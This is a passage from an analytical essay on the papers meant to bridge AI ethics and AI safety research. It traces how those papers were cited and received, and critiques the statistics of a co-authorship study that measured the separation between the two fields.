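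The Montreal summary also shows how easy it was to keep using the old labels. It named the four dimensions at the start without defining them. It then credited the paper with a "helpful distinction between near- and long-term" and defined both terms in bullet points. A hurried reader could have come away with a more clear-cut version of the two categories that Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to rely on less.

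### The papers as a reading list

Some time after January 2021, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum answered a question about the divide by saying that people had discussed it a lot and listing three papers: Baum's from 2018, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's, and Stix and Maas's. The member gave only the titles and didn't explain what each paper argued or how they differed. The list left out Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper, which had received the closest reading on the same forum, and Baum's article on the medium term.

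The commenter thought there shouldn't be much conflict, because everyone wanted AI to be safe, beneficial and responsible, and cited the papers to support that opinion and to show that the question was not new. By then, at least one person thought of the papers as a set and could list them when asked, which is a modest success for position papers. There is no indication in the comment of whether the person who asked the question read any of them.

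The person who came closest to describing a change of mind in these exchanges credited a book, not one of the five papers. In a reply agreeing with the commenter, they said *The Alignment Problem*, by the journalist Brian Christian, had made it really clear to them that all of this was part of the same problem area. The book is a popular account that covers both biased algorithms and the control of advanced AI.

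In another discussion on the forum, someone called for solidarity and bridge-building over the short-term harms of AI, and a sceptic asked what that would involve. The sceptic said that anyone who wanted effective altruists to spend money on reducing present harms would have to show that this did more good than their other causes. A participant who sided with the near-term camp answered with the example of a council where 30% of members care about present harms and 30% about existential risk. Neither group can pass anything alone, but together they have a majority for a combined bill.

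This is close to Stix and Maas's case for cooperation, but they wanted both communities to support the same policy for different reasons, whereas the council members trade votes on separate policies. The participant also feared that the best time for such an alliance had been several years earlier, before distrust became entrenched. Stix and Maas had warned in 2021 that the opportunity would not last.

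Another forum member, asked again for something concrete, linked to a post in which Gideon Futerman called the two causes a shared battle. A reader who followed the link found the post unsatisfying because it mostly argued that the groups should work together, which the reader didn't dispute. The same complaint would apply to many of the bridging papers. These readers accepted cooperation in principle but wanted to know what they would have to give up for it, and the papers cover this least.

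### Larks's annual reviews

Every year the forum author Larks surveyed a large amount of AI safety research to help donors choose between the organisations that produced it. These reviews covered more research than the Alignment Newsletter, and Shah called the 2020 edition a stark demonstration of how much his newsletter left out. A paper's absence from the newsletter therefore would not show that safety readers had ignored it.

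It is not yet known whether Larks's reviews discuss any of the five papers. The *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison* is the obvious edition to check for Baum's first paper, which went online that year. According to one edition, fewer strategic pieces were changing Larks's views than in earlier years, so Larks tended to value them less. Larks would probably have counted a paper about how two communities should deal with each other as a strategic piece.

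Larks's reviews also used "near" and "far" to describe different approaches within AI safety. One approach, modeled on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was to make today's machine-learning systems safer, on the theory that much more advanced AI would grow out of them. Larks thus saw near-term work as something that could reduce long-term risk, a connection between the two time horizons that didn't involve anyone from AI ethics.

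### What the institutes did

Most institutes only announced the papers. The Centre for the Governance of AI's page for Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper reproduces the abstract without comment. The Future of Humanity Institute gave Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper another title, "Near term versus long term AI risk framings", which keeps both labels that the paper questions. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's article got one sentence in the EA Newsletter (2019), among other news from ÓhÉigeartaigh's centre. Such notices publicised the papers, but someone could write one without agreeing with the paper or even reading it.

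The Cambridge essay that urged researchers to look 5 to 15 years ahead is much more than an announcement, but it is best read as a continuation of the bridging authors' own argument. Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, a researcher at ÓhÉigeartaigh's centre, wrote it. The essay listed Whittlestone as affiliated with the same centre. It appeared in *Digital Future(s)* (2020), a collection of short pieces on technology and society published by the Trust & Technology Initiative, and Whittlestone sat on that initiative's steering group.

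Whittlestone and Avin took the argument further. They said that near-term research tends to react to scandals after the damage is done, citing racial bias in software that scores offenders and DeepMind's use of data from a London hospital, while long-term research relies on assumptions too abstract to guide decisions today. They called this an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict while people can still change it, and the technology is hard to change once its effects are clear. They argued that studying the period between the near and long term would need new methods, because existing ones favour either deep technical expertise or broad public participation. They asked the field as a whole to work this way, not every research group.

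None of the essay's eleven references is to a bridging paper, though they include an article by Maas on international law, a report that ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and AI Now's study of discrimination in the AI industry. Where the essay describes research clustering into near-term and long-term groups, it says only that "many have pointed out" the pattern. A citation count would therefore miss this essay, even though it is one of the clearest continuations of the bridging argument and was written by one of that argument's own authors. The essay also shows that people close to the papers could treat the argument as common knowledge.

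Of the two, only Avin could have been persuaded by the papers, but he had probably reached a similar position through his own work. He had written in 2019 about ways to explore possible AI futures, and he ran role-playing games in which players acted as governments and companies over the next 10 to 30 years of AI development.

The two Cambridge centres also set up a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, to study how AI might have "long-lasting or extreme impacts on society". That wording specifies the duration and scale of the effects but not how advanced the AI has to be, which fits Prunkl and Whittlestone's advice to distinguish impacts from capabilities. Whittlestone had worked at both centres.

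## What later authors use the papers for

An author may build a whole study on a cited paper, or may cite it only to support a general statement such as "many have argued". Citation counts treat both uses the same way. Telling them apart requires reading the passage around the citation to identify its citation function, meaning its purpose in the text.

### Four uses and a rough test

Later authors can use a bridging paper in at least four ways:

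- as evidence of a divide between researchers
- as support for the claim that near-term and long-term issues overlap
- as a premise or method, when the new work takes over an idea or a set of categories and does something further with it
- as a target for criticism

A quick way to tell whether a citation is a premise is to check whether the argument still works without it. An author who cites a paper as evidence of a quarrel could cite a newspaper instead. A citation showing that the concerns overlap is nearly as easy to replace, because many people have claimed this. But an author who sorts papers by Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions needs those dimensions to do the sorting.

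Criticism is harder to judge. A critic may write a whole article in reply to a bridging paper, and that article would not exist without the paper. But the bridging authors were asking researchers to work differently, and a critical reply doesn't show that anyone took up their recommendations. Of the four uses, only use as a premise shows that a paper shaped later research in the way its authors hoped.

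The test can mislead in both directions. Influence doesn't always leave a citation, as with Whittlestone and Avin's 2020 essay. And the statement "we build on this work" is evidence of influence only if the later author goes on to use the work.

Three of the works that cite the papers are about the divide itself. One is by Stix and Maas, who were bridging authors themselves, and another is Häggström's 2024 essay. The third, *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, describes the two camps as stereotypes and tries to debunk them. The table lists the main ways each work uses the papers.

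| Citing work | Bridging paper cited | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and Maas | All four earlier papers | Evidence of a divide |
| Stix and Maas | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Premise (the call they answer) |
| Stix and Maas | Prunkl and Whittlestone | Premise (a list of disagreements they extend) |
| Bristow and colleagues | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Evidence that the tension is old |
| Bristow and colleagues | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh; Stix and Maas | Support (earlier calls for common ground) |
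| Häggström | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | Support for overlap |
| Häggström | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh; Stix and Maas | Evidence of how people describe the divide, and a target |

Both premises are in the work by bridging authors.

### What Stix and Maas built on

Stix and Maas wrote that they wanted to take up Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's call to bridge near-term and long-term challenges. The call motivated their paper, but little in their argument would change without it, since they also describe the split themselves.

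Stix and Maas made more use of Prunkl and Whittlestone. They accepted its four dimensions and added two questions on which people could also disagree. One was how long the consequences of near-term issues last. Someone who expects them to fade, or to be outweighed by much larger trends, will give near-term work a low priority. MichaelA had raised nearly the same objection on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2020. Stix and Maas answered that near-term problems affect how vulnerable a society will be to later dangers, and that effects already visible in surveillance, job automation and military AI will probably grow as the technology improves.

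The other question was how much anyone can do now about policies that will matter later, when AI systems and regulation may be very different. They thought people overstated the difficulty of acting early, because current research and policy might stay useful for longer than sceptics assume.

Deleting Prunkl and Whittlestone would leave both questions without their starting point, so this citation passes the test, but it supports only one step of the argument. When Stix and Maas discussed possible joint policies, they didn't place any of them on the four dimensions. They took their central idea, the incompletely theorized agreement, from constitutional law.

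Stix and Maas cited Baum's two bridging papers mostly to show that the split existed and that medium-term issues mattered. A different work of his, about preparing for catastrophes, contributed more to their proposal. It suggested that measures to make society more resilient often bring near-term benefits too, so people can support them without agreeing on the deeper reasons. That is very close to an incompletely theorized agreement. Counting citations to Baum's reconciliation paper would therefore credit the wrong work for his influence on Stix and Maas.

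Baum, Prunkl and Whittlestone commented on a draft, according to the acknowledgements. Rohin Shah of the Alignment Newsletter and the philosopher John Danaher also did. The premises therefore spread among people who were already reading one another's drafts.

### What outsiders took from the papers

Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra later wrote on the same subject in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, published in *AI and Ethics* in September 2023. The journal page for Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's article lists their paper as a citing work, but the list can't show how the paper uses the citation. Because Danaher had a part in the earlier draft, the paper is also a less independent sign of interest than it looks.

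Häggström and Bristow et al. both soon cited Sætra and Danaher's article alongside the bridging papers by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh and by Stix and Maas. Häggström cites the three as examples of writing that uses the time labels, while Bristow et al. cite them as examples of writing that seeks common ground. Anyone classifying citations therefore has to judge each citation separately rather than assign each paper a single function.

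Bristow and colleagues first cite Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh for the remark that the tensions had existed for several years, which any earlier account of the quarrel could have supported. Later they write that many people have called for more nuance and common ground, and they cite eleven references. These include the three articles, a *Wall Street Journal* report, a magazine essay, two social media posts and a forum post by ÓhÉigeartaigh.

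Bristow and colleagues cite a survey of experts and a 2024 article by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner for the claim that the two groups have a lot of common ground. They also say that both groups support many of the same policies. This was Stix and Maas's subject, but Bristow and colleagues cite two other organisations instead, one of them the Center for AI Safety.

Bristow and colleagues have some ideas that resemble those in the bridging papers closely enough to suggest a debt, but they credit other sources. They warn that the picture of two camps could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and credit a social media post by the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell. Stix and Maas had already used the same phrase, crediting a study of the nanotechnology debate. Bristow and colleagues also replace the two camps with a chart of many separate questions on which views vary. Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed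 something very similar in 2020, but Bristow and colleagues adapted their own chart from an April 2023 social media post by Emma Bluemke, and cite neither Prunkl and Whittlestone nor Baum. They may have absorbed the idea indirectly, but it is at least as likely that several people independently noticed that two categories were too few.

### A citation that fits two categories

Häggström cites Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh in two consecutive paragraphs. In the first, he cites them to support the idea that AI ethics and AI safety overlap. He says the distinction between the two reflects a real division of labour, but that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh and many others have stressed the grey areas and continuities.

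In the second paragraph he says that people often phrase the distinction as near-term against long-term issues, citing Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, Stix and Maas, and Sætra and Danaher as examples. He then argues for abandoning the terms. Someone who reads only the sentence with the citation will record the papers as evidence of how people describe the divide, but someone who reads the whole paragraph will record them as a target for criticism.

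The paragraph is the better unit for labelling this citation, because Häggström gives the examples to reject the wording they share. But his criticism is mild. He says the terms have become misleading, so his complaint is about forecasts that changed after 2019. He has also just relied on Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's main point, so it seems fairest to give the citation both labels.

Häggström's proposal depends on other people's forecasts of advanced AI, not on either label, so the choice of label doesn't affect the question of influence. He could have made the proposal with different examples if Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had never published.

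### The large studies of the divide

Roytburg and Miller set out to measure the gap between AI ethics and AI safety, which is an obvious reason to cite the bridging papers, but they cite none of the four published from 2018 to 2020. They also make no use of incompletely theorized agreements. They point to a TED talk as a sign that the divide has become explicit. Cave does appear in their reference list, as a co-author of a review of responsible AI in practice, which they cite for the complaint that recommendations from AI ethics can be hard for engineers to implement.

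Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to the bridging papers' subject. They argue for what they call "critical bridging", which means stating openly where the two fields disagree while looking for problems they can work on together. One version of their paper cites Stix and Maas, but a version from March 2026 makes the whole argument for bridging without citing any of the five papers, so the argument can't depend on Stix and Maas.

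In the March version, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a *Nature* editorial, a magazine essay and a newspaper report as evidence of the tension. For existing research on where the fields meet, they cite two of their own earlier papers. They also warn that researchers who keep to separate agendas may rediscover one another's concepts without citing them. Something similar seems to have happened to the literature on bridging near-term and long-term concerns.

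They do cite an article on international AI governance that Maas co-wrote, as an example of work on "AI-assisted coups", but they drew their examples at random from the papers they had labelled. A citation like this fits none of the four uses, because the article serves only as data.

Neither study tested Prunkl and Whittlestone's framework by sorting papers along its four dimensions, though either could have. Roytburg and Miller classified papers by keywords. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted them by the risk each paper discusses and the remedy it proposes, with categories such as discrimination, adversarial attacks and lack of monitoring. Among the works discussed here, only Stix and Maas use the dimensions, to describe people's opinions.

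The dimensions may be hard to apply on a large scale because abstracts often leave out the necessary information. In the March version, the annotator saw only each paper's title and abstract. These are usually enough to tell that a paper is about facial recognition, but they seldom show how long the authors expect the harm to last or how certain they are that it will happen. Prunkl and Whittlestone had asked researchers to state such beliefs explicitly, so a classification by their dimensions would work best on papers whose authors had already followed that advice.

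### Have the labels gone out of date?

Häggström argues against the labels because forecasts have shortened so much. According to Häggström, the most ambitious analysis from 2020, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. Stix and Maas wrote that a number of AI researchers expected high-level machine intelligence within five decades. Häggström noticed that the estimates of 2024 were much shorter and tended to be shortest around San Francisco and Silicon Valley.

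Bristow and colleagues also argue that both labels are inaccurate. Bias and inequality, called "near-term", will be around for the foreseeable future, and uncontrolled AI, called "long-term", may do serious harm within a decade. They add that "near-term" can suggest that people who work on bias and inequality are short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters those who claim to look far ahead.

Bristow and colleagues recognise that changing the names doesn't solve the problem. Concern for future generations is also an ethical position, which is ignored when "ethics" is reserved for one side. Reserving "safety" for the other implies that a biased policing system doesn't endanger the people it misidentifies. They also object to "alignment", which can make a discriminatory hiring decision sound like a mechanical fault.

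The best reply is that most of the bridging argument still holds without the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Forecasts that very advanced AI will arrive sooner make Prunkl and Whittlestone's advice to separate timing from capability more useful, because it and immediate effects no longer look like opposites. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's claim that present choices constrain later ones also becomes more urgent if those later choices are only a few years away.

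Baum's 2020 paper holds up less well. He defined the medium term by capability, so the concept still makes sense, but his best-supported example was governance institutions that last for decades. If AI passes through the middle range in a few years, that period could end before a new institution is fully staffed. Whittlestone and Avin's window of 5 to 15 years has a similar problem because it now overlaps with many forecasts for the long-term breakthrough.

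### Values and power

Critics can also object that time was never the main issue. Bristow and colleagues think the dispute stems partly from disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Safety researchers generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build it, while ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all.

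Even people who agreed on that probability could want different things. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, because it aims to protect the greatest number of people, including those not yet born. Ethics researchers tend to prioritize people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Roytburg and Miller call this a contrast between control and justice, and report the complaint that safety research leads to "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until speculative risks are dealt with.

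Some of the disagreement is about power, and knowing reliably when human-level AI will arrive would not settle it. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers see AI safety as a small and uniform group, mostly highly educated white men from well-off backgrounds, who present their own priorities as those of humanity. Critics add that talk of extinction helps technology companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing regulators' attention away from copyright, surveillance and pay.

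The bridging authors have a good answer to disagreements about values. Prunkl and Whittlestone had named moral disagreements among the causes of the divide, and Stix and Maas designed their proposal for people who can't agree on reasons. For example, a utilitarian and an egalitarian can both support an audit of the same system. Häggström adds that safety researchers could put less weight on distant generations when they argue in public, because on forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon, the people at risk include everyone now alive. That would remove one moral disagreement, but only for readers who believe the forecasts.

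The answer on power is weaker. Someone who thinks the other community already has too much influence over governments may refuse to sign a joint proposal they fully agree with, because signing would add to that influence. Some ethics researchers would first want safety researchers to accept that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, and so helps them do harm, whether or not the risk is real. Stix and Maas ask neither side for such a concession. Bristow and colleagues believe that outright opponents of bridging are a minority, but they offer no survey to support this. They also considered the subject so sensitive that they withheld seven of their references and named no one who helped them.

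### Competition for money and attention

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including public attention and funding. If they are right, telling both groups they have a lot in common won't help a foundation choose between them when it has only one grant to award. Baum had left such cases to ordinary political compromise.

The best reply is that the resources may not be fixed. Häggström points out that attention to AI safety could take attention from AI ethics, or could make people more interested in the effects of AI generally, so that both fields gain. He cites two preliminary studies from 2023. Erich Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after news coverage of existential risk surged that spring, and found signs of a substantial increase over the rest of the year. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people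 who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with problems in AI ethics.

Neither study settles the matter, as Häggström says. GPT-4 came out in the same spring and would have drawn attention to every kind of AI problem, so Grunewald's figures can't show how much attention ethics would have received without the talk of extinction. Friedrich measured what people supported, not how foundations or universities divide their budgets. Together, the studies cast doubt on the claim that safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room" when it comes to public attention, but they provide much less evidence about grants and jobs.

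Cooperation can cause problems even when resources grow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a pattern in which the two groups share conferences and committees, agree that one will handle fairness and the other alignment, and never work out how the two interact. An incompletely theorized agreement could easily lead to this. Stix and Maas saw a related danger in agreeing hastily on one policy, which could end the discussion before it led both communities to prefer another.

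Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging the two fields, but concede that they may underestimate the value of confrontation where a compromise would weaken regulation or merely let companies look responsible. They leave open how to choose when the fields recommend incompatible measures.

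## Whether ethics and safety researchers write papers together

A joint paper is stronger evidence of cooperation than a citation, because its authors have to agree on a question and put their names to the same answer. A count of joint papers can also show cooperation that citations of the bridging papers would miss, since researchers can write together without having heard of Baum or of Stix and Maas. But the count is a strict test, because none of the bridging authors mainly asked for joint papers.

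Roytburg and Miller, of Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, carried out the largest test of this kind. They released it as a preprint in December 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. Their best-known result is that more than four in five collaborations stay within one field. The separation between the fields is probably real, but several of their figures show less than they seem to.

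### Six researchers and seven links

In a co-authorship network, each point is a researcher, and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho work on AI safety and have written a paper together, which makes three links. Dia, Eli and Fay work on AI ethics and have also written a paper together, which makes three more. If Cho and Dia have written a paper together too, the network has seven links, six of which join people from the same field.

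Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group, so here it is 6/7, or 86%. It can also be calculated for each field. Four links involve a safety researcher, and three of those join two safety researchers, so homophily for safety is 75%. The figure for ethics is the same. Both are lower than the overall figure because the link between Cho and Dia counts only once in the overall total but counts against both fields.

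A broker is an author who lies on many of the shortest paths between the groups. Ana's shortest path to Eli takes three steps, going through Cho and then Dia. Of the nine pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, six are connected through Cho. If Cho left, Ana and Ben would have no path to anyone in ethics.

To judge whether 86% is high, we need a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows what would happen by chance. One kind keeps all seven links in place and assigns the three "safety" and three "ethics" labels at random. Six of the 15 possible pairs of people share a label, so the average homophily after shuffling is 40%. Two of the 20 ways to assign the labels give 86%. Chance alone would therefore produce the real result one time in ten, which is too often to conclude much from six people.

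The other kind, rewiring, keeps each person's number of links but changes whom they are linked to. This tests whether the pattern of links is unusual. Shuffling tests whether the fields fit that pattern, and it leaves the links in place, so Cho and Dia stay in the middle of the network whatever labels they receive.

### From 102,329 papers to 6,442

Roytburg and Miller started with all 102,329 papers from twelve publication venues between 2020 and 2025. Four of the venues are general AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) and five cover research on language. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available.

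They then kept only papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which left just under 12,000. From these, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to select the papers whose main topic, based on title and abstract, was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

The keywords alone worked poorly. In the preprint's appendix, Roytburg and Miller report testing them on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. Even the first two figures are inflated, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The language model did much better. Two people checked a sample of 120 of its decisions and agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other.

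A third of the final papers came from the language venues, and about a fifth came from FAccT (814) and AIES (535). So "ethics" here covers far more than the community that meets at those two conferences. For example, "hate speech" is an ethics keyword, but someone who builds a hate-speech detector for a language conference may have no view on the dispute over superintelligence.

They used the keywords again to label the papers. Each paper's score was its number of safety matches divided by its total number of matches. Papers that scored 1 were labelled "pure safety" (2,874 papers), those that scored 0 "pure ethics" (2,959), and those in between "mixed" (609). They also scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers.

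This was a strange choice, because the prompt had also asked the language model to name the field of each paper it let through. The safety list includes very ordinary words, such as "testing" and "validation", so a study of biased hiring software could be classed as mixed because its abstract mentions testing. Only 9.5% of papers were classed as mixed, which suggests that this wasn't common. But one stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed, however many papers they have written.

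The author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers. By the study's own labels, 27% of them had published only on safety, 22% only on ethics and 51% on both. If each person had written exactly two papers, picked at random from the 6,442, about 59% would have published on both, and the figure would be higher for people with more papers. The actual share is lower, so these authors do specialise somewhat.

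### Is 83% a lot?

Homophily in the author network was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller don't explain why the overall figure is higher than both, but it is probably because links between the groups count in both groups' totals and only once in the overall total. For example, a network with 47 links inside safety, 36 inside ethics and 17 between them has homophily of 83% overall, 73% for safety and 68% for ethics. The same arithmetic reproduces all ten sets of homophily figures that they report to within about a tenth of a percentage point, so the calculation appears to have used only two groups.

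The paper doesn't explain what happened to the mixed authors, who are half of the network, and its definitions make the 17 cross-field links puzzling. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because the joint paper must match at least one keyword, and that match would make one of them mixed. In the toy network, if Cho and Dia's paper were about bias, Cho would be a mixed author instead of a pure safety author.

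So the cross-field links can't all be what they seem. The calculation may have put each mixed author in the field they lean towards, or it may have used some other set of labels. The first seems more likely. If so, the paper is wrong to describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work only in one field, because many of those people have published in both.

The share of links within a group expected by chance is easier to establish. The network has 1,233 pure safety authors (55%) and 1,003 pure ethics authors (45%). If they chose co-authors at random, about 50.5% of links would be within a group (0.55² + 0.45²). Counting the mixed authors as a third group lowers this to 38.1%. If the mixed authors were instead divided between the two fields, the group sizes are unknown, but the number of link ends in each field can be worked out from the published percentages, which also gives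 an expected share of about 51%.

A standard formula turns this into a measure of separation. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, subtracted the homophily expected by chance from the observed homophily, then divided the result by the largest value it could have taken:

r = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score (r) of 0 means random mixing and 1 means total separation. For the author network, r is (0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or about 0.66. Newman found 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in a 1992 San Francisco study, and 0.59 for American college football teams, which play mostly within their own conference. By that standard, the two AI fields are very separate.

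However, an author's field in this study depends on the same papers that create the links, whereas a football team's conference is settled before the season starts. Two co-authors share at least one paper, which makes them more likely to get the same label.

Counting shared papers when assigning authors to fields could make co-authors match more often. Suppose every author has three papers and shares one of them with a given co-author. A coin toss decides whether each paper is safety or ethics, and authors belong to the field of most of their papers. If the shared paper is safety, each of the two has a 3/4 chance of being a safety author. They end up in the same field with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, even though the labels are random. Teams that publish together repeatedly would match even more often.

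Roytburg and Miller found their result statistically significant under both null models, but neither deals with this problem, because shuffling authors' labels separates those labels from the authors' papers. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels from them. Homophily of 83.1% would probably pass that test too, but by a smaller margin than the 33 points between it and 50%.

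They also built a second network that links any two papers sharing an author. Homophily there was 71.2%, against about 52% expected by chance, which makes r about 0.40. Of the links that involve a pure safety paper, only 46.5% lead to another safety paper, so more than half lead to an ethics paper. This network gives prolific authors a lot of weight, since someone with 20 papers creates 190 links. Still, the two literatures look much less isolated in this network than in the headline figure.

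### Brokers and fragility

About 46 authors, the top 1% by number of co-authors, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. The abstract gives the second figure for 5% of papers, but the results are for authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a small elite and would collapse without it. To test this, they removed the best-connected authors in stages and measured the shares again, both in the real network and in the null models.

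| Authors removed | Group | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| 0 | Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | Top 1% | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% |
| 50 | Top 5% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | Top 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 | Top 5% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | Top 5% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

In the first row, where the labels are random, the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of the paths, so only about five of the 58 percentage points have anything to do with the division between safety and ethics. The rest arises because a few well-connected people lie on most of the paths between any two sets of researchers, which is also why Cho and Dia stay in the middle of the toy network.

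This is normal in science. *Who is the best connected scientist?*, an earlier analysis of co-authorship networks, found that on average 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to other scientists go through a single collaborator. The comparison with rewired links shows that the real network is more concentrated than the number of co-authors each person has would predict. But any network made up of research groups might be similarly concentrated, even without two rival fields.

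Roytburg and Miller rely heavily on the finding that the share of paths running through the top 1% of authors falls to zero after removing the 100 best-connected authors. The share also falls to zero in both null models, as we should expect, because the top 1% is only about 46 people and removing the 100 best-connected authors removes nearly all of them.

They also write that connectivity drops far faster in the real network than in the null models, but their figures for the top 5% show the reverse. Removing 200 authors lowers that share by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links.

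This share is a poor measure of fragility. If the remaining paths all go through other people, that suggests the network can manage without its top authors. A network is fragile if removing Cho cuts Ana and Ben off from ethics researchers altogether. A test for that would count the safety–ethics pairs still connected after each removal and compare the count with the null models. Roytburg and Miller don't report this.

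Their better evidence for the importance of brokers is that homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when they removed the 400 best-connected authors. Those authors therefore wrote across the divide more than others did, but they are almost 9% of the network, which is more than a handful of people.

### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller also measured separation by the share of researcher pairs connected within a given number of steps. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. The appendix to the preprint gives the share connected at each distance.

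| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a random safety researcher than to a random ethics researcher. This fits better with a well-connected safety field and a scattered ethics field than with two close-knit, separate camps. Team size may be part of the reason, since the pure safety papers have 9,634 pure authors, while the pure ethics papers, which are slightly more numerous, have only 7,264. At seven steps, the safety–ethics figure is one point below the average of the safety–safety and ethics–ethics figures, a difference that Roytburg and Miller found was not statistically significant.

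The 21.5% is also a doubtful baseline, because it is higher than the 19.3% average for pairs within the same field. If the random labels had gone only to pure authors, the expected figure would be the average over all pairs of pure authors, about 18.6% given the sizes of the two groups. The shuffle must therefore have included mixed authors, who are better connected, probably because they have written more papers. Some of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% comes from pure authors having fewer connections of any kind. Against 18.6%, the gap is less than two points.

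When the measure counts frequent co-authors as closer together, the distances between the fields are a little longer, but the averages look much the same.

### Why this can't measure the bridging papers' effect

Even if homophily really is 83.1%, Roytburg and Miller can't tell whether it was higher or lower before the bridging papers. Their data start in 2020, when two of the bridging papers were already out, and they combine all six years into one network. The number of papers in the network rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so about two-thirds date from 2023 or later.

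The same method would be hard to apply to earlier years, because FAccT and AIES, the two venues where ethics researchers are easiest to find, started after Baum's first paper was published. A yearly series from 2018 would still be useful, but it would need to account for everything else that brought the fields together or pushed them apart in those years.

The study's choice of venues is also a problem because it leaves out journals, preprints and forums. Prunkl and Whittlestone's AIES paper is therefore the only bridging paper that could be in the data. If an ethicist read Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh and then wrote a journal article with a safety researcher, the network wouldn't contain the link. Safety researchers who publish only preprints and posts would be missing.

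Roytburg and Miller say that they measured social and institutional separation, which doesn't rule out an exchange of ideas. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) cites their study as evidence of "citation homophily", but the study contains no citation data. Researchers can read and cite each other's work without ever writing a paper together, and that is closer to what most of the bridging papers recommended.

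### Brokers within AI safety

A much smaller study suggests that a network can depend on brokers without having two hostile sides. Some social science PhD students mapped co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and posted a draft on LessWrong, asking readers to check the list. The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The students chose the papers by hand to capture what people in the field regard as its canon, starting from well-known work and checking their choices against four expert reading lists.

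More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Authors with more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of the total but over 60% of the leading brokers, and most of them had moved between universities, companies and nonprofits mid-career. The students also measured whether institutions worked mainly with others of the same type, and got 0.087 on a scale where 0 means random mixing. Universities were the most central institutions, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a great deal but collaborated less with other institutions.

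AI safety also relies on a few well-placed people to connect its researchers, and nobody takes that as proof of a schism within the field. This is a reason to read the 58.0% cautiously. The students' study isn't direct evidence about the divide between ethics and safety, because the students didn't collect AI ethics papers for comparison.

The selection of papers may also have shaped the result. Canonical papers tend to come from famous people who know one another, so a network built from them probably looks better connected than the whole field. One reader thought 200 papers was far too few and pointed out that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers alone. Fellows on such programmes often list their university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that both points needed checking.

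### Older maps based on citations

Before either of these studies, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had looked for AI safety research in a map of the whole scientific literature, which groups papers into clusters based on the citations between them. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched the map for clusters on robustness (keeping a system reliable in unusual conditions or under attack), interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning (having a system learn what people want rather than giving it a fixed goal).

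They used keywords to find 42 candidate clusters and read titles to cut the list to 13. They then sampled papers from each cluster and dropped any where fewer than 40% of the sampled papers looked relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers. They estimated that safety research might make up less than 1% of all AI research.

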